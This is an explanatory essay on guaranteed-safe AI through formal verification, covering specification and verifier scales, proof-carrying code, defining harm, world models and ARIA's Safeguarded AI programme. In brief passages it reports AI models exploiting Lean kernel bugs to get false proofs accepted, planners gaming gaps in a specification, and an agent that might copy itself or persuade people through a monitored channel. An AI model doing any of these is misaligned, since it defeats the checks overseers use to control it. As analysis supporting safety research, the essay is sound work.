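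| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (0–2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with learned concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee, or various kinds of testing (0–5) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6–7) | A known share of the possibilities covered (8), a sound limit on the probability of failure (9), or a proof short enough to read (10) |

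"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. But even a level 9 proof gives little assurance if the world model is a black-box simulator that nobody understands. Level 5 on the separate world-model scale requires no world model, because the property holds whatever the world is like. The round-trip theorem about the compression program lean-zip comes close to that level, since it covers every file below a size limit, whoever made it.

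### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do something provably impossible.

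One proposal is for powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, called proof-carrying code. Secure devices would also check physical actions before they happen. In the main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. The design program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

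AI models used the Lean kernel bugs of 2026 to get proofs of falsehoods accepted, which weakens the premise about false proofs. A safety system that relies on proof therefore needs more than one kernel.

Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final proof-carrying programs will mostly not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. AI would instead discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a network, rewrote it in Python and proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. A language model's abilities are much harder to extract than a method for addition. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid extraction by letting the network stay uninterpretable if the verifier can check its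 outputs.

### The earlier list of obstacles

Several of the difficulties were on record before either proposal. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, list five challenges:

- modelling an environment when nobody can name all the variables that matter,
- writing a specification for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian,
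- modelling a system that keeps changing as it learns,
- building tools fast enough to generate tests and verify large systems, including their probabilities, and
- designing learned systems to be correct from the start instead of checking them afterwards.

They advised specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, a specification can require a car to keep its distance from every object without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. They also recommended finding assumptions about the environment that the system can monitor as it runs. The braking car's monitors follow both pieces of advice. Seshia, who knew these obstacles well, also co-wrote the newer proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

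Neither piece of advice solves the problem for a general assistant, because "harm" is no easier to define for a whole assistant than for one of its parts. By contrast, keeping a distance is easy to define for a whole car.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. They cite attempts to define it through cause and effect, and suggest using several specifications at once where no single one is adequate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing.

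Comparing the system with one that does nothing works in some cases. If chlorinated water makes 1 person in 100,000 ill and untreated water makes 1 in 100 ill, treating the water reduces harm. But suppose the system's sensors detect lead in the pipes and it tells nobody. By the same comparison it has caused no harm, even though it could have warned the residents. A baseline of "what a careful operator would have done" would count the failure to warn as harm, but it requires a definition of a careful operator.

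A rough definition of harm is less likely to be enough when an AI system searches for the best plan, because the search will favor plans that score well under the definition even if they harm people in ways it omits. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system is good at planning. They also want specifications that a system can fully satisfy, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score.

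Proponents of the method reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. This is true, but an error in that statement has different consequences for a guarantee. A slightly wrong training objective may still produce a useful assistant, and developers can correct the objective when they see bad behaviour. A guarantee covers only what the specification contains, and someone who relies on it may stop looking for harms that the specification omits.

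### Modelling people and biology

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world models are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person, he writes, would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell, which is simpler than a human cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need initial measurements, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

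A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Dickson's essay was published, objects that the proposals also include narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Checking that property doesn't require simulating bodies. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences and a rule about how similar an order may be to any of them, which a program can check by comparing strings of letters.

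Proving that a machine makes nothing on the list is useful, but it doesn't rule out all harm. An AI model might design a dangerous virus that resembles nothing on the list, and only biological evidence can show whether the list is long enough. Dickson's objection therefore applies to a proof that the machine makes nothing harmful, but not to this narrower proof.

#### Conservative models

A world model can allow a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. The toy car's shield treats wind this way. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling humans, since an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible.

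A model that allows people to do anything keeps the guarantee valid but can make it impossible to obtain. Seshia and colleagues warned that such models of city traffic would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. The problem is worse with a general assistant. If the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, some reader in it will misuse almost any answer, and only an assistant that gives no answers will pass verification. To permit useful answers, the model has to assume that people won't do certain things.

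#### Probabilistic bounds

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% for 100,000 steps. A system that runs for years needs an extremely small ε, or a way to stop and check the model against what has actually happened.

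The guarantee also requires knowing ε. Engineers can measure how often brakes perform worse than expected, but they have no record of how a society reacts to a technology it has never seen. A strong planner can also raise ε, as the delivery planner did by favouring roads that were longer than the map showed.

They also reply that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the system might propose, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit, which would put it at level 1 on the scale.

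### From the proof to the physical machine

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The verification didn't cover the landing or the possibility of a faulty transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

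Part of this disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates, as they do for bridges, but objects to calling those estimates guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for models by pointing out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Their definition explicitly allows a probability of failure above zero, so Dickson is wrong to treat their proposal as mostly a promise of zero failures. His criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they describe things as "provably physically impossible".

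He also raises a more practical difficulty. Even with a valid proof, people can't tell whether the DNA synthesiser they bought matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring, or whether the chatbot on a distant server is the verified version. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks cryptographic signatures before acting, and Dalrymple and colleagues add sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. These devices would help, but someone has to build and inspect them. Ammann lists the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem.

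Errors in physical theory are less of a worry, because for most systems a worn brake or a missing variable will matter long before new physics does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

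### What AI has made cheaper

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the two hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They wanted people to write the specification, with help from AI. Dickson predicted a year later that AI would help with proofs but much less with models and specifications.

Proofs did become much easier to produce. Ammann's open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, agents verified parts of a widely used compression library and ported a verified compiler to Lean. That year, Levent Alpöge and Claude also produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November.

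Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would have little information about the outside world and little scope to seek power. Instead, general-purpose models became good at proofs. This made proofs available sooner, but the systems that propose them can also look for bugs in the proof checker.

Specifications have become easier to write, but people still have to check them. Even the best model in Agarwal and colleagues' tests got more than a fifth of its specifications for programming-contest problems wrong. Those problems came with exact statements of what was wanted, and nobody has written one for "harm". Ammann had every reason to be optimistic, since she directs a programme that depends on getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems, yet she writes that doing so "remains genuinely hard".

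There is less evidence of progress on world models. AI can write a model as a program and suggest variables that people forgot. But someone still has to compare the model with the world, and a faster prover doesn't speed up a brake test or a clinical trial. Even the languages for writing such models are still a research topic. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects lists 22 theory teams working on languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

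Results from 2025 and 2026 support the reply that AI would make proofs practical to produce, and they support working in narrow domains. Conservative models and probabilistic bounds work for simulated cars and robots, though sensor errors and changing conditions limit them. None of these results tests a guarantee against harm from a general assistant. Dickson was too pessimistic, though, in expecting AI to give major help against serious AI threats only once it was superhuman, if ever. Cyberattacks are a serious threat, and general-purpose models are already proving properties of security-critical software. These proofs concern the program itself, so engineers need to model much less of the outside world.

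### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas so far, has moved in the same direction. This £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains that this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper" that would check its outputs.

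The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine teams would develop numerical safety guarantees for particular applications. In November, ARIA's programme cancelled an £18 million strand to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every new leading model had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to be developed without ARIA's money. His preferred first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites.

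The programme then dropped the planned second phase for physical applications, although existing projects continue to completion. One reason given on ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect people from a model that others can run without it. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

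ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals requires machine-checked proofs with clearly stated threat models and assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of experts attacks each verified system.

As of early December 2026, the programme page lists no results from these attacks and no finished demonstration. Its most detailed example is a project on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. This is useful groundwork for a world model but does not yet provide a guarantee about deliveries.

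HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017, gives better evidence that verified security can work. It produced verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. According to Ammann's letter, expert attackers couldn't break the software. The ARIA projects will show whether AI can extend that result to much larger systems at a reasonable cost.

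### From memory safety to serious harm

The properties in the table run roughly from the easiest to specify to the hardest.

| Property | What the specification must define | What the model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A program never misuses memory | Permitted reads and writes | The programming language |
| Nobody logs in without valid credentials | Credentials and sessions | The computer, and what an attacker can do to it |
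| An agent changes no order without the customer's confirmation | Orders and recorded confirmations | The database, and every route to it |
| A car never touches an obstacle | Positions and distances | Brakes, sensors, road and weather |
| A DNA machine makes no listed pathogen | The list, and how similar is too similar | The machine, and how buyers could join separate orders |
| A system causes no serious harm | "Harm", "cause" and "serious" | People, institutions, biology and the system's future effects |

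Memory safety is the easiest to define because the programming language determines its meaning. Experts can write the definition once and use it for thousands of programs. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly call the login rule "quite easy" to formalise, but a thief with a stolen password satisfies it, because the rule covers only credentials and the owner wanted to keep out the wrong people.

For the first three properties, a complete record of what happened inside the computer would show whether the system broke the rule. For the car, investigators also need measurements from the road. For serious harm, people can have all the facts and still disagree about whether the system caused the harm or whether it was serious.

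Proving narrow properties can still prevent some of that harm. If a proof shows that an AI agent can reach the internet only through one monitored channel, the agent can't copy itself to another computer by any other route that the proof's model covers. But the agent could still use the permitted channel to persuade someone to do something dangerous, and the proof doesn't cover what that person does.
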